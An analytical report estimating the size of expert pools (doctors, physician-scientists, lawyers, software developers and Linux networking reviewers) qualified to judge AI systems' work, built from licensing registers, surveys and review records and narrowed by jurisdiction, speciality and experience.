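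The two are much closer in a narrower comparison. The WHO's figure of 67.9 health workers per 10,000 people in 2025 covers doctors, nurses, midwives, dentists and pharmacists, according to Amar Ujala's *दुनिया में डॉक्टरों की संख्या बढ़ी* (2026). In a world of 8.2 billion people, that is about 56 million workers. Knight and colleagues' figures for the same groups add up to 63.6 million, including dental and pharmaceutical assistants. If doctors made up the same share of both totals, the WHO figure would imply about 13.2 million doctors, near the bottom of the 13.1 to 18.2 million interval. The true WHO number is probably somewhat higher, because the assistants in Knight and colleagues' total lower the doctors' share of it.

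Neither source is clearly better for counting potential judges, because registers can still list people who have stopped practising and surveys can include people who call themselves doctors but have no licence.

Both counts will change as doctors retire. Anews reports that nearly a quarter of doctors in 122 countries are over 55, and nearly a third in high-income countries. If a quarter of the 15.1 million are over 55, about 3.8 million would reach retirement age within roughly a decade, including many of the most experienced specialists.

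### From doctors to specialists

Knight and colleagues do not divide doctors by specialty. The WHO figures in Our World in Data's *physicians per 1000 people* (2026) also combine generalists and specialists, and they come with a warning that training differs between countries. Narrowing the count to specialists therefore has to start from national data.

The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) surveyed 5,917 American doctors in 2022 and weighted their answers to represent the whole profession. *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Engaged in Research in the US* (Browne, 2024) reports the results for four broad groups. The headcounts below are the paper's percentages multiplied by 937,035, the number of doctors active in the United States in 2020.

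| Group | Share of US doctors | Doctors | Share who do any research | Doctors who do any research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 30.9% | 290,000 | 7% | 19,000 |
| Medical specialties | 17.5% | 164,000 | 26% | 43,000 |
| Surgery | 18.2% | 171,000 | 17% | 29,000 |
| Other | 33.4% | 313,000 | 13% | 40,000 |

The first column of percentages is measured from the sample, and the other figures are modelled. Doctors in medical specialties are about four times as likely to do research as those in primary care. A count of all doctors would therefore be a poor guide to how many could judge research in a particular specialty.

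These groups are still much too broad for judging frontier-level work. A heart surgeon and an eye surgeon are both in the surgery group, but neither could safely judge the other's hardest cases. The survey's sample of 5,917 is too small to divide much further. A specialty with 100,000 American doctors would contribute about 630 people, enough for a reasonable estimate, but one with 1,000 doctors would contribute about six.

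To count a small specialty, an analyst needs a national register or a certification board's list, which names everyone who has qualified. The analyst should remove people who have retired or moved abroad, and count anyone with two certificates only once when combining specialties. The analyst should also compare certificates carefully across countries, because one country may certify a subspecialty that another treats as part of general surgery or paediatrics.

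A small specialty can have very few researchers. *Physician‐scientists in the United States at 2020* (Garrison and Ley, 2022) describes a programme that trained 34 researchers in critical care and trauma for children, all but one of whom were still active in research at follow-up. Such a programme may have trained a large share of the people in its country who could judge AI work in the specialty, and an analyst could contact everyone on its list.

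### Why one survey finds ten times as many researchers

Browne reports that 14% of American doctors do research. One speaker quoted in *Sustaining the Biomedical Workforce*, a National Academy of Medicine workshop summary from May 2026, said that physician-scientists make up just 1.3% of doctors, while another speaker at the workshop cited the 14%. Both figures can be right because a doctor can do research without being counted as a physician-scientist.

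The AAMC asked doctors what percentage of their working time they spent on research in a typical week, and Browne counted anyone who gave a figure above zero. This includes a surgeon who spends two hours a week enrolling patients in somebody else's trial. The AAMC notes in its brief on the survey that its "physician scientists" include people who may be only peripherally involved in research.

The workshop speaker's 1.3% probably comes from a series by the American Medical Association (AMA), which asks doctors to name their major professional activity. In 2020, 12,289 of the 937,035 active doctors, or 1.3%, named research, according to Garrison and Ley. This count leaves out a professor who spends 60% of the week with patients and 40% running trials.

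| Definition | Share of US doctors | Doctors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any research in a typical week | 14% | 131,000 | Measured share (sample) |
| More than 10% of working time | 2.3% | 22,000 | Modelled from the sample |
| Research as major activity, 2020 | 1.3% | 12,289 | Measured |
| More than half of working time | 0.5% | 4,700 | Measured share (sample) |

Most of the tenfold gap disappears at the second row, because 84% of the doctors who do research spend no more than a tenth of their time on it. Counting time instead of people closes nearly all of the gap. If the three groups in Browne's data spend an average of 5%, 30% and 75% of their time on research, then research by the 14% of doctors who do any takes up about 1.5% of the profession's working time. That is about 14,000 full-time equivalents, close to the AMA's headcount. The averages are assumptions, so the close match is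 partly luck.

The last two rows should be closer, since someone whose major activity is research would normally spend most of their time on it. One reason for the difference is that the AAMC surveyed practising doctors and may have missed some who no longer see patients. *NIH research funding and early career physician scientists* (Garrison and Deschamps, 2014) points out that the AMA also includes doctors in research fellowships. Only 29 people in the AAMC sample spent more than half their time on research, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95% interval for their share is 0.3% to 0.9%, below the AMA's 1.3%.

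Non-response could also bias the AAMC's results. *Physician Engagement in Addressing Health-Related Social Needs and Burnout* reports that 55% of those who had taken part in the previous survey replied, but only 21% of those newly invited did. Doctors who do research may be more willing to answer questions from an association of medical colleges, which would make the 14% figure too high.

### Has the number of physician-scientists fallen?

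The AMA series shows a long decline in the number of doctors whose main activity is research. Garrison and Deschamps report 16,743 in 1982 (3.6% of the profession) and 13,557 in 2011 (1.6%). Garrison and Ley extend the series to 2020, when the number was 12,289.

The number of physician-researchers fell by 27% between 1982 and 2020, but their share of all doctors fell further because the number of doctors roughly doubled. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1982 level of 16,743, their share would still have fallen from 3.6% to 1.8%. An estimate of a judging pool needs the number of people, so the percentage exaggerates the loss.

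The size of the decline also depends on the starting year. *Intrinsic Motivation, Attitudes, and Practices of Young Physicians Regarding Scientific Research* describes a fall from 4.7% in the 1980s to about 1.5% today, but the 4.7% is from 1984, near a short peak. The number of doctors counted as researchers rose from 16,743 in 1982 to 23,268 in 1985, then dropped to 17,847 in 1986. More than 5,000 doctors are unlikely to have left research in one year, so the drop more likely reflects a change in the survey or in how the AMA processed it.

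Other measures have not fallen in the same way:

| United States | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors whose major activity is research | 13,557 (2011) | 12,289 (2020) | −9% |
| Students in MD-PhD programmes | 5,010 (2011–12) | 5,830 (2020–21) | +16% |
| Doctors on full-time medical school faculties | 109,791 (2011) | 140,983 (2020) | +28% |
| Doctors receiving their first major NIH grant | 498 (2010) | 559 (2020) | +12% |

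All of these figures come from Garrison and Ley. Almost all of the growth in faculty was in clinical departments, where many doctors mainly treat patients, so it is a poor measure of growth in research. In basic science departments, the number of doctors rose only from 3,559 to 3,638.

**MD-PhD programmes** combine a medical degree with a research doctorate, so their growth is better evidence of interest in research. But its effect on the workforce is small and slow. If the programmes take eight years, 820 extra students mean about 100 more graduates a year. The AMA's count of researchers fell by about 140 a year over the decade, so nearly all the extra graduates would have to work mainly in research to offset most of the loss. In 2020, doctors with both degrees were on average 45.5 years old when they received their first major NIH grant.

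The number of doctors that NIH funds has been more stable. AAMC's *Physician-Scientists in Academic Medicine* describes it as relatively flat over many years. In Garrison and Deschamps' data, doctors received 447 first major grants in 1985 and 498 in 2010. The number fell to 367 in 2015, then rose to 559. Because the swings are so large, the 12% increase in the table depends mostly on which years are compared.

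A loss of trainees could explain why the AMA count fell while the number of established investigators held steady. The number of doctors on NIH's main institutional training grants fell from about 1,700 in 2003 to 1,111 in 2011, while the AMA's count of researchers fell by 964. If all the trainees had named research as their major activity, their decline would account for about 60% of the AMA decline. Losing trainees would have little immediate effect on the number of experienced judges, but it would leave fewer people to replace them.

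There is no sign of a recovery since 2020. The 1.3% share quoted at the 2025 workshop is the same as in 2020. If the number of physician-scientists kept falling at the same rate, it would be about 11,500 in 2026. The speaker who quoted the 1.3% also reported that 49% of 260 people surveyed in 2024 had considered leaving their careers. The sample was small, and many who consider leaving will stay.

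NIH grants offer a rough check on the AMA's total of 12,289. Doctors received 25% of first major grants in 2020. If they also made up 25% of the 50,043 principal investigators whom NIH supported in 2025, about 12,500 doctors led NIH-funded projects that year. That is close to the AMA's total, but the two groups differ because some NIH investigators spend most of their time with patients, and some full-time researchers work for drug companies and have no NIH grant.

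### Why 196,000 is not a safe world total

Multiplying 15.1 million doctors by 1.3% gives about 196,000 physician-scientists worldwide. Uncertainty in the number of doctors alone gives a range of 170,000 to 237,000, but the 1.3% figure is a larger source of uncertainty.

Using 1.3% everywhere assumes that doctors in every country are as likely as American doctors to work mainly on research. The United States has about 6% of the world's doctors, so this method also gives it about 6% of the world's physician-scientists. That is implausibly low for a country that publishes 12% of all science and engineering papers and about 25% of those in leading journals. In many poorer countries, doctors have too many patients and too little research funding for 1.3% of them to work mainly on research. Niger, for example, has about one doctor per 10,000 people.

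The share may be higher elsewhere. Singapore's largest public health group, SingHealth, raised its share of physician-scientists from 1% to 10% after it formed a partnership with a medical school, according to the National Academy of Medicine summary. In a survey of 532 young doctors at 12 hospitals in eastern China, 40% had led or been deeply involved in a research project. Neither figure is comparable with 1.3%, because the summary does not define SingHealth's physician-scientists and the Chinese survey covered past projects rather than doctors' main activity. If 40% of all Chinese doctors counted as physician-scientists, China alone would have about 1.8 million, nine times the supposed world total.

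A better method is to divide the number of American physician-scientists by their share of the world total, as for biologists. The shares below are the same ones used there and are still assumptions.

| US doctors counted | US share 25% | US share 18% | US share 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,289, with research as major activity | 49,000 | 68,000 | 102,000 |
| 22,000, with more than 10% of their time on research | 88,000 | 122,000 | 183,000 |

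Even the highest of these is below 196,000. A reasonable estimate is that about 70,000 doctors worldwide (range 50,000 to 100,000) mainly do research, and about 120,000 spend more than a tenth of their time on it. The second number is more useful for finding judges, because a professor who sees patients three days a week and runs trials on the other two can know the research as well as anyone.

Adding these people to the 590,000 biologists in the central estimate for biology could count many doctors with a PhD in a biological science twice. In 2020, American medical schools alone had about 14,000 full-time faculty members with both a medical degree and another doctorate.

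### Treatment decisions and biomedical claims

The number of physicians qualified to judge an AI system's work depends on what the system has produced. If it recommends that a patient stop taking a blood thinner five days before an operation, the judge has to weigh the risk of bleeding against the risk of a clot, given the patient's kidney function, other drugs and medical history. Surgeons, anaesthetists and cardiologists make such decisions routinely, and many have never published a paper. They can also check the advice against published guidelines. For common conditions, hundreds of thousands of doctors may be qualified to judge, before accounting for their availability.

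The pool of qualified judges shrinks quickly when the patient has a rare disease or several treatments have already failed. The best judge may then be one of the few doctors who have treated similar cases, whether or not they do research. Data companies that recruit physicians to write or grade AI benchmarks therefore need to know which conditions their recruits treat, as well as whether they hold a licence.

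Suppose the system claims that blocking a particular protein would stop a leukaemia from becoming resistant to treatment. An experienced leukaemia doctor can say whether resistance is a serious problem and whether patients could tolerate the drug. But judging whether the evidence supports the claim requires knowledge of the protein, the laboratory methods and how such experiments go wrong. Robert Lefkowitz of Duke University told the workshop that medical schools often limit basic science to a year or less, so a medical degree alone is weak evidence of this knowledge.

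Even among doctors who do research, few work on questions of this kind. Browne found that 11.7% of American doctors do clinical research, which studies patients, and 0.9% do basic science. In 2020, that would have been about 110,000 clinical researchers and 8,400 basic scientists, with some doctors in both groups. The 110,000 figure is a reasonable starting point for estimating how many could judge a claim about a clinical trial, though many of these doctors spend only a few hours a week on research and may never have designed a trial.

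Laboratory claims often need a biologist as well. Garrison and Ley cite a study in which 67% of NIH grantees with only a medical degree worked on people or human tissue, compared with 39% of those with only a PhD. For the leukaemia claim, an evaluator would do better to ask a doctor who treats the disease and a biologist who studies the protein than to look for one person who can do both. The evaluator should also record which part of the claim each judged, because even if both approve it, only one may have given an expert opinion on the laboratory evidence.

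## Lawyers and legal specialists

Lawyers need a licence in most countries, as doctors do, so a licensing body has usually counted them. But a world total is less useful for lawyers than for doctors, because law varies more between countries than medicine does, and most lawyers know the law of only one or two places well.

### The International Bar Association's twelve million

The best-known world figure is over twelve million lawyers, from the *IBA report on the social and economic impact of the legal profession* (2024). The International Bar Association (IBA), which represents lawyers and national bar associations, produced the report with help from the consultancy McKinsey in collecting and analysing the data. The figure includes private practitioners, in-house counsel, judges, prosecutors, academics and government lawyers. That breadth suits an estimate of who could check AI work, since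 a judge or a law professor may assess a legal argument better than many practising lawyers.

The same report gives a total of 20 million "legal professionals", made up of about 12 million lawyers, 4 million paralegals and 4 million operational and administrative staff. The International Bar Association's press release, *Economic impact of the legal profession valued at $1.6tn* (2024), uses the 20 million figure, which readers could mistake for a count of lawyers. Neither total includes notaries, whom the IBA treats as suppliers to the profession, like translators. In much of continental Europe and Latin America, notaries are trained lawyers who draw up property deeds and company documents, so both totals omit some of the people best able to check those documents.

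A footnote cites international and national bars, the World Bank, a 2021 benchmarking report on law departments and a McKinsey economic database. It does not explain how the IBA combined these sources, or how it treated inactive members and people registered with two bars. The figures for paralegals and for other staff are each exactly a third of the number of lawyers, which suggests that someone applied a ratio, so I would treat the 12 million as a modelled estimate.

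The IBA breaks the 20 million down by region, as a share of population. If lawyers make up 60% of legal professionals in every region, as they do worldwide, the shares give these numbers:

| Region | Legal professionals, share of population | Lawyers | Range from rounding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 0.9% | 3.6 million | 3.4–3.8 million |
| North America | 0.7% | 1.6 million | 1.5–1.7 million |
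| Asia and Oceania | 0.1% | 2.9 million | 1.5–4.4 million |

The North American result is plausible, because the United States alone has nearly 1.4 million active lawyers. The Asian result is very imprecise, because the region includes China and India, and rounding the share to one decimal place makes the count uncertain by nearly 3 million lawyers. The International Bar Association itself warns that accurate counts are difficult where people without formal legal training provide legal services.

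Figures for individual countries would be a better test, and the IBA must have some, because one of its analyses compares lawyers per head with income inequality in 34 countries.

### Two American counts

The American Bar Association's *ABA National Lawyer Population Survey* (2024) found 1,322,649 active lawyers in the United States. The total is the sum of active lawyers resident in each state, based on figures from state bars and licensing agencies. It excludes people with inactive licences but includes anyone who keeps an active licence while doing other work.

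The 2024 figure has since been revised upward. *How Many Lawyers Are in the US?* (Hickey, 2026) gives ABA counts of 1,355,963 for 2024 and 1,374,720 for 2025. The 2023 figure was revised by a similar amount, from 1,331,290 to 1,363,126, so one or more states probably corrected their numbers. Comparing the original 2024 figure with the 2025 figure would give growth of 3.9%, nearly three times the actual 1.4%.

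Some state figures look doubtful too. South Carolina had exactly 11,090 lawyers in both 2023 and 2024, and Vermont had 2,198 in both years, so the ABA may have reused old numbers. Oklahoma's count fell by 8.7% in a year, from 13,415 to 12,245. A change in reporting standards is a more likely cause than a sudden loss of lawyers, since licensing agencies sometimes make such changes, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyer population 15% higher than 10 years ago, new ABA data shows*. The national total also includes 43 lawyers in Palau, which is an independent country. These problems have little effect on the national total, but they could badly distort an estimate for one small state.

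The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts jobs instead of licences, reports 864,800 lawyer jobs in 2024 (*Lawyers*), 12% of them held by self-employed lawyers.

Hickey quotes a lower BLS figure of 731,340, without a date, and explains that it comes from a survey of employers. LawFuel's *Average Lawyer Salary 2026* (2026) gives 747,750 from the May 2024 edition of that survey, so 731,340 probably belongs to an earlier one. The survey leaves out self-employed lawyers and the partners of unincorporated firms. Many of the most experienced specialists are partners, so the larger BLS figure is a better starting point for estimating the pool of judges.

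| United States | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Active lawyers, 2025 | 1,374,720 | Measured |
| Active lawyers, 2024, revised | 1,355,963 | Measured |
| Active lawyers, 2024, as first published | 1,322,649 | Measured |
| Jobs as a lawyer, 2024 | 864,800 | Measured (partly from samples) |
| Lawyers working for an employer, May 2024 | 747,750 | Measured (sample) |

By the revised count, there were about 491,000 more active lawyers than lawyer jobs in 2024, or 36% of all active lawyers. Some of them are judges and law professors, whom the BLS counts in other occupations. Others run companies, hold political office or have retired but kept their licences.

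The gap already existed in 2008. *Employed full time* (2026), a series from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service, shows 645,000 lawyers employed full time that year. That was 56% of the ABA's count, but the series leaves out part-time and self-employed lawyers.

The number of law graduates gives a rough check on the two counts. American law schools had 38,937 graduates in 2024, according to Hickey. Of these, 93.4% found work, and 84.3% of those with work took jobs that required or anticipated a licence, which makes about 30,700 new lawyers. Thirty-five years at that rate would produce 1.07 million lawyers. This total lies between the two counts, as expected if many people leave legal work but keep their licences.

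If jobs were 64% of active licences everywhere, as in the United States, the IBA's 12 million would fall to about 7.7 million. That figure is too low, because it excludes the judges and academics the IBA meant to include. Still, the choice of definition alone can change the world total by several million.

### Registers in other countries

The same problem arises in other large jurisdictions, where the registers follow different rules.

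| Jurisdiction | Who keeps the register | Does it include the inactive? |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Solicitors Regulation Authority and Bar Standards Board | The roll of solicitors includes people without a practising certificate; counts of certificates do not |
| India | State bar councils | Yes, unless a council has checked who still practises, because enrolment does not normally expire |
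| Brazil | Ordem dos Advogados do Brasil | Totals of registrations in good standing leave out cancelled ones, but still include people who pay and do not practise |
| China | Ministry of Justice | Mostly not, because the count covers people with a current licence to practise |

The registers also differ in which active legal professionals they cover. Brazilian judges and prosecutors cannot practise as lawyers while in office, and Chinese judges and prosecutors do not hold lawyers' licences, so both countries' registers omit groups that the IBA counts. A Brazilian lawyer who regularly works in a second state needs a supplementary registration there, so adding up the state registers would count that person twice. I would not try to rebuild the 12 million figure country by country without current totals from all four places, adjusted for these differences.

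### One licence, one jurisdiction

American lawyers do not have a national licence. The highest court in each state sets the rules for admission, and a lawyer who wants to practise in several states usually needs a licence from each, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. For most questions of family, property or criminal law, the relevant count is therefore the state's. These are the six largest in 2025, from Hickey's list:

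| Jurisdiction | Active lawyers |
|---|---|
| New York | 190,015 |
| California | 181,048 |
| Texas | 99,867 |
| Florida | 80,976 |
| District of Columbia | 65,824 |
| Illinois | 61,945 |

These six have almost half of the country's active lawyers, while Wyoming had 1,726 in 2024. If an AI system drafts a will under Wyoming law, few of New York's 190,015 lawyers could check it. An even smaller share of the world's twelve million lawyers could, since most have never read a Wyoming statute and many could not read one in English.

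Adding up everyone on the state rolls, rather than only each state's residents, would overstate the national total. On Michigan's roll, 1,196 of 6,626 active young lawyers (18.1%) lived outside the state, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *Young Lawyers Section Demographic Report, 2025* (2025). If the same share of all lawyers on every state's roll lived out of state, the rolls would add up to about 1.68 million names for 1.37 million people. The ABA avoids this by counting only residents, but its state figures therefore omit people who are qualified in a state and live elsewhere.

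Lawyers sometimes know the law of places where they are not licensed. Many US states admit lawyers from other states without a new exam, and their commercial laws are similar. American patent, immigration and bankruptcy law is mainly federal, so a specialist in Ohio may know it as well as one in Texas. Companies from other countries often choose English or New York law for their contracts, and specialists far from London or New York learn to work with it. An analyst should therefore count the specialists who work with the relevant law, including those licensed elsewhere.

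### Registers of specialists

Most law licences do not specify a field. The BLS describes environmental, family, intellectual property, personal injury, securities and tax lawyers, among others, but counts them all as one occupation. The IBA attributes 28% of the world's legal revenue to corporate work and 25% to litigation. If the 12 million lawyers were distributed in the same way, about 3.4 million would do corporate work. That is surely too high, because corporate clients pay much larger fees and the 12 million include judges and academics, who earn no fees.

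**Patent practitioners** have the most useful register. To represent inventors before the US Patent and Trademark Office, a person must pass a separate exam and typically needs a background in science or engineering, so registration is evidence of both legal and technical knowledge. The register includes patent agents, who have passed the exam but are not lawyers. It leaves out lawyers who argue patent cases only in court, where they do not need the extra qualification.

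Some American states certify specialists in fields such as family law or tax. Certification is voluntary, and a well-known tax lawyer with plenty of clients may see no reason to apply, so the lists give a minimum number of specialists. Tax lawyers can also take a further law degree in the subject, but a count of those degrees would include some people who have moved on to other work.

Lawyers who argue appeals have no comparable register. Admission to the bar of the US Supreme Court is a poor substitute because many lawyers obtain it without arguing there. Published judgments usually name the lawyers on each side, so an analyst could list those who had argued at least two appeals on a subject in the past five years. This method resembles counting a scientist's recent papers, but it misses lawyers whose cases settle.

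Law schools list their full-time faculty, often with their subjects. Professors may know a body of case law in more depth than any practising lawyer, and their articles show what they have worked on. But some have never negotiated a contract, so they would be poorly placed to judge whether the other side's lawyers will accept a clause. Some also hold no licence and would be missing from the ABA's count.

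### From a national total to a small pool

Suppose one AI system writes an opinion on whether a ranch in Wyoming has lost its right to river water by leaving it unused. State law decides that. Another system drafts an application for an American patent on an antibody, which depends on federal law. The two pools start from the same national count:

| Who remains | Wyoming water right | Antibody patent | Status |
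|---|---|---|---|
| Active American lawyers, 2024 | 1,356,000 | 1,356,000 | Measured |
| Those where the law applies | 1,726 | 1,356,000 | Measured |
| Those working as lawyers (64%) | 1,100 | 865,000 | Modelled |
| Those in the speciality (2% and 4%) | 22 | 35,000 | Assumed |
| Those who know the narrow topic (all and 1%) | 22 | 350 | Assumed |
| Those with enough experience and no conflict of interest (half) | 11 | 170 | Assumed |

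Filtering by jurisdiction removes 99.9% of the lawyers in the first case but none in the patent case. The patent pool shrinks later, when lawyers are filtered by technical subject, much as a scientific field divides into subfields.

The Wyoming figure depends heavily on the assumed 2%. In a dry state with many ranches, 5% might be closer, which would raise the final number to about 28. Lawyers licensed in Wyoming but living elsewhere could add a few more. For patents, an analyst could replace the 4% with a count from the official register, then search published patents to find the practitioners who had recently handled antibodies.

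Conflicts of interest may rule out more than half of a small local group. Lawyers who know the river well probably know it because they have represented a ranch, a town or a mine that takes water from it, and their duties to those clients can continue after the case ends. Much of their best work is also confidential advice that they cannot show to an AI developer. A data company's count of recruited lawyers is therefore hard to interpret without their jurisdictions and fields.

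### When competent lawyers disagree

Some errors in legal work are easy to identify. Any careful lawyer with access to a legal database, and many paralegals, can tell when a brief cites a case that does not exist or relies on a repealed statute. Checking whether a real case supports the point it is cited for takes more skill, but competent readers will usually agree on whether it does.

Legal specialists may disagree about a question that no court has settled. Two water lawyers could read the same statute and reach opposite conclusions, each for reasons that a judge might accept. Both may have done their work well, whereas if two referees disagree about whether a mathematical proof is valid, at least one of them is wrong. Even a court's judgment does not always show which lawyer gave better advice, because a client can lose by a single vote in a case that its lawyer reasonably expected to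 win.

A grader in such a case should assess the opinion's reasoning as well as its conclusion. The grader should check whether it identifies the right issues, uses current law, deals with the strongest opposing authority, and gives a fair idea of the risk. These judgments depend on what the work is for. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes lawyers as both advocates and advisers. A court brief should make one side's case as strongly as it honestly can, but the same text would be poor advice to a client who needs to know the chance of losing.

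A majority vote can hide disagreement. Suppose 80% of qualified lawyers would accept an AI system's opinion and 20% would reject it. The opinion would win a majority on about 90% of randomly chosen panels of three and about 94% of panels of five. The larger panel makes approval look more certain, although a fifth of qualified lawyers would still reject the opinion. An evaluator should report the split and ask the dissenters for their reasons, because one of them may have noticed an error that the others missed.

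Another test is to compare an AI system's forecasts with later court decisions. The system could estimate the chance of winning in each of 100 pending cases. If it gave each a 70% chance, about 70 should succeed. Scoring the forecasts would need few specialists, but the results could take years, and most disputes settle before judgment. A contract may never reach a court, sometimes because good drafting prevented a dispute.

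The choice of judges also affects the result. A lawyer who always represents employers may find an employer's argument more convincing than a lawyer who represents workers would. A panel should include lawyers from both sides, which is easy to arrange for New York employment law. For the Wyoming water right, a panel of five would use nearly half of the 11 people available, and most of those 11 might usually represent the same kind of client.

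## Software developers and expert code reviewers

Software developers are not licensed, so no licensing body keeps a list of them as it would for lawyers. Most published estimates of the number of developers worldwide come from companies that sell data or tools, and the best-known estimates differ by more than 20 million people. Even the lowest is far larger than the number of people who could review a difficult change to an operating system or an encryption library.

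### The published totals

SlashData, a market research firm, estimates in *Global Developer Population* (2025) that there were 48.4 million developers worldwide in the third quarter of 2025. Evans Data, another market research firm, gives 27 million in an undated post, *Global Developer Growth and AI Adoption*. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, gives 20.8 million for 2025 in its *Developer Ecosystem Data Playground*.

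| Estimate | Date | People | Who counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlashData, all developers | Third quarter of 2025 | 48.4 million | Anyone involved in a software project |
| SlashData, all developers | Early 2025 | 47.2 million | The same |
| SlashData, professionals | Early 2025 | 36.5 million | Those who do it professionally |
| Evans Data | Undated | 27 million | Probably professionals only |
| JetBrains | 2025 | 20.8 million | Professionals only |

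All five figures are modelled. SlashData publishes its headline number for free and sells breakdowns to companies that want to know how many customers they could have, while Evans Data sells a *Worldwide Developer Population Report* (2025). Their customers may welcome a large total, which is a reason for caution but not evidence that either firm inflated its figure. A bigger problem is that outsiders cannot repeat either calculation, because Evans Data keeps its model secret and SlashData only outlines its method.

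### How SlashData calibrates its surveys

In *There are 47.2 million developers in the world* (2025), SlashData's research director, Kostas Korakitis, described how the firm reached this estimate. It starts with the number of accounts on GitHub, where developers store and share code, and on Stack Overflow, where they ask each other questions. It adds employment statistics from the United States and the European Union. It combines these figures with its own surveys, each of more than 10,000 developers, and weights the answers to correct for over-represented groups.

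Suppose, for illustration, that developers hold 30 million GitHub accounts and 60% of survey respondents have one. The world would then have 30 / 0.6 = 50 million developers. If the true share were 75%, the answer would be 40 million. People who answer online surveys about programming may be unusually likely to use GitHub, which would make the estimate too low. Duplicate and abandoned accounts would make it too high.

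SlashData uses its surveys to divide the world total of developers between regions, rather than assuming that other regions have as many developers per person as America or Europe. A survey that reaches more people in one country can therefore make that country's workforce appear to grow. Its figure for Greater China rose from 2.4 million to 5.8 million in three years, which is hard to explain by hiring alone.

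### Amateurs, students and job titles

SlashData's early 2025 total includes 10.7 million amateurs, equal to about half the difference between its total and Evans Data's. An older Evans Data release, *Worldwide Professional Developer Population of 24 Million Projected to Grow*, describes its estimates as counts of professionals. JetBrains also leaves out hobbyists and students.

A gap of 9.5 million remains between SlashData's count of professionals and the Evans Data total. SlashData's broad definition probably explains some of it, because Korakitis counts anyone involved in a software project in any capacity. Nearly 9 million of SlashData's developers use visual tools, which let people build applications with little or no code. Many of these developers may also write ordinary code, so subtracting all 9 million could remove too many.

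The JetBrains estimate provides a check against official labour statistics. JetBrains takes the number of people in relevant occupations from national statistical offices and Eurostat, divides it by population, and projects the rate forward. Job titles are a problem here too, because the American occupations include database administrators, software testers and statisticians, while a physicist who writes simulation software would count as a physicist.

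For countries without data, JetBrains uses a rate near the bottom of the range for the region, which probably makes its world total too low. When it tested its model on past years, the forecasts were off by 14% on average. An error of that size in the world total would be about 3 million people, far less than the gap of nearly 16 million between that total and SlashData's estimate of professional developers.

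SlashData and JetBrains also disagree about North America, where official statistics are good. SlashData reports about 9.5 million developers there, or 7.3 million professionals if the worldwide split applies. The scale on JetBrains's chart of the largest countries ends at 4.4 million, so its estimate for the United States can be no higher than that. Adding Canada in proportion to its population brings the total to at most about 4.9 million.

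SlashData's *Global Developer Population 2019 Community Edition* counted 13 million professionals in 2019, slightly fewer than the 14.1 million in the JetBrains series. By 2025 SlashData's figure had nearly tripled, while the JetBrains figure had grown by 48%, to 20.8 million. Different definitions alone cannot explain this difference in growth unless one of the definitions, or the people answering the surveys, changed. SlashData warned in 2019 that any choice of who counts as a developer is arbitrary. The JetBrains figure is the better starting point for a judging pool, because most of the people it counts write or test software as a job.

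### Experience and doctorates

Years of experience are the simplest substitute for a licence. JetBrains estimates that India has 2.85 million professional developers, of whom 244,000 (9%) have at least 16 years of experience. That is slightly fewer than the 269,000 who are 40 or older. The world has 5 million professional developers aged 40 or older, so if the ratio were the same worldwide, about 4.5 million would have at least 16 years of experience.

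This figure is rough because people in other countries may start programming earlier or later in life. The experience data also come from a survey, and JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) warns that the company's customers may have been more likely to answer. A worldwide breakdown by experience would remove the uncertainty about other countries but not this possible bias.

Years of experience also don't show what someone knows. A developer who has built shopping websites for 20 years has probably never had to decide whether two processors can safely change the same piece of memory at once. Reviewing code doesn't identify an expert either, since two-thirds of the Indian developers do it as part of their work.

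American institutions awarded 2,982 research doctorates in computing in 2024, including 2,195 in computer science, according to NCSES. Assuming a 35-year career and the past decade's growth of 4.1% a year, the stock formula used for mathematicians gives about 56,000 people. A doctorate helps identify people who can judge a new cryptographic scheme or a theorem about algorithms, but it is much less useful for identifying people who can review a device driver.

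### Reviewers of the Linux kernel

Large open-source projects provide better evidence than age or degrees, because their records show who reviewed which code. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on servers and phones, has some of the best records. In *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, Corbet (2026) counted 14,251 changes from 2,362 developers, 489 of them first-time contributors, in the version released in April 2026.

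Many new Linux kernel contributors do not stay long enough to become reviewers. *Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) reports that 36% of an earlier group of 5,424 first-time contributors never contributed to another release. Only about 20% of the group contributed to any release in 2025.

Reviewers of a Linux kernel change can add a "Reviewed-by" tag with their name. In version 7.0, 54% of changes had one. The other 46% may still have had a careful reader, because the maintainers responsible for each part of the kernel decide which changes to accept. Maintainers add their own sign-off when they accept someone else's work, and in version 6.19, 20 people supplied about 47% of these sign-offs.

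The Linux kernel's official directory, *List of maintainers* (2023), names maintainers and designated reviewers for each part of the kernel and gives the part's status. "Odd Fixes", for instance, means that the maintainer has little time for it. The Linux news site LWN found parts that developers were still changing but that had no active maintainer on the list, so an analyst should compare the names in the directory with recent reviews.

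### How many people could review kernel networking code

Jakub Kicinski, a maintainer of the Linux kernel's networking code, ranked its reviewers for version 7.0 in *netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)* (2026). He lists the top 15 by changes reviewed and the top 15 by messages sent. Together, the two lists contain 18 people.

Kicinski links 11 of the 18 people to particular work, such as Intel's network drivers or embedded devices. Only two of those 11 are linked to the core code that all network traffic depends on. The seven not linked to particular work include the maintainers. If all seven can review core code, about nine of the 18 could judge a difficult change to it.

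| Who remains | People | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Professional developers worldwide | 20.8 million | Modelled |
| Contributors to Linux 7.0 | 2,362 | Measured |
| Leading networking reviewers | 18 | Measured |
| Those able to review core networking code | 9 | Assumed |

The lists leave out qualified people who review less often or work elsewhere. Kicinski's rankings of authors add 13 names, though they may not all be experts in difficult networking code, since even deleting an old driver counts as a contribution. Companies also employ engineers who build private networking systems and never send changes to Linux. If there were three such people for each of the 31 names, the networking pool would be about 120 people, and perhaps 60 could judge core code.

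The estimate of 9 to 60 is therefore wide, and most of the uncertainty comes from people who leave no public record. The same method would work for a compiler or an encryption library whose developers keep public review records. An evaluator who needs independent reviewers should also record their employers. Meta and Red Hat staff reviewed more networking changes than staff at any other company, so either firm would have to exclude many of the leading reviewers to get an outside opinion on its own code.

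### When developers produced twice as much code

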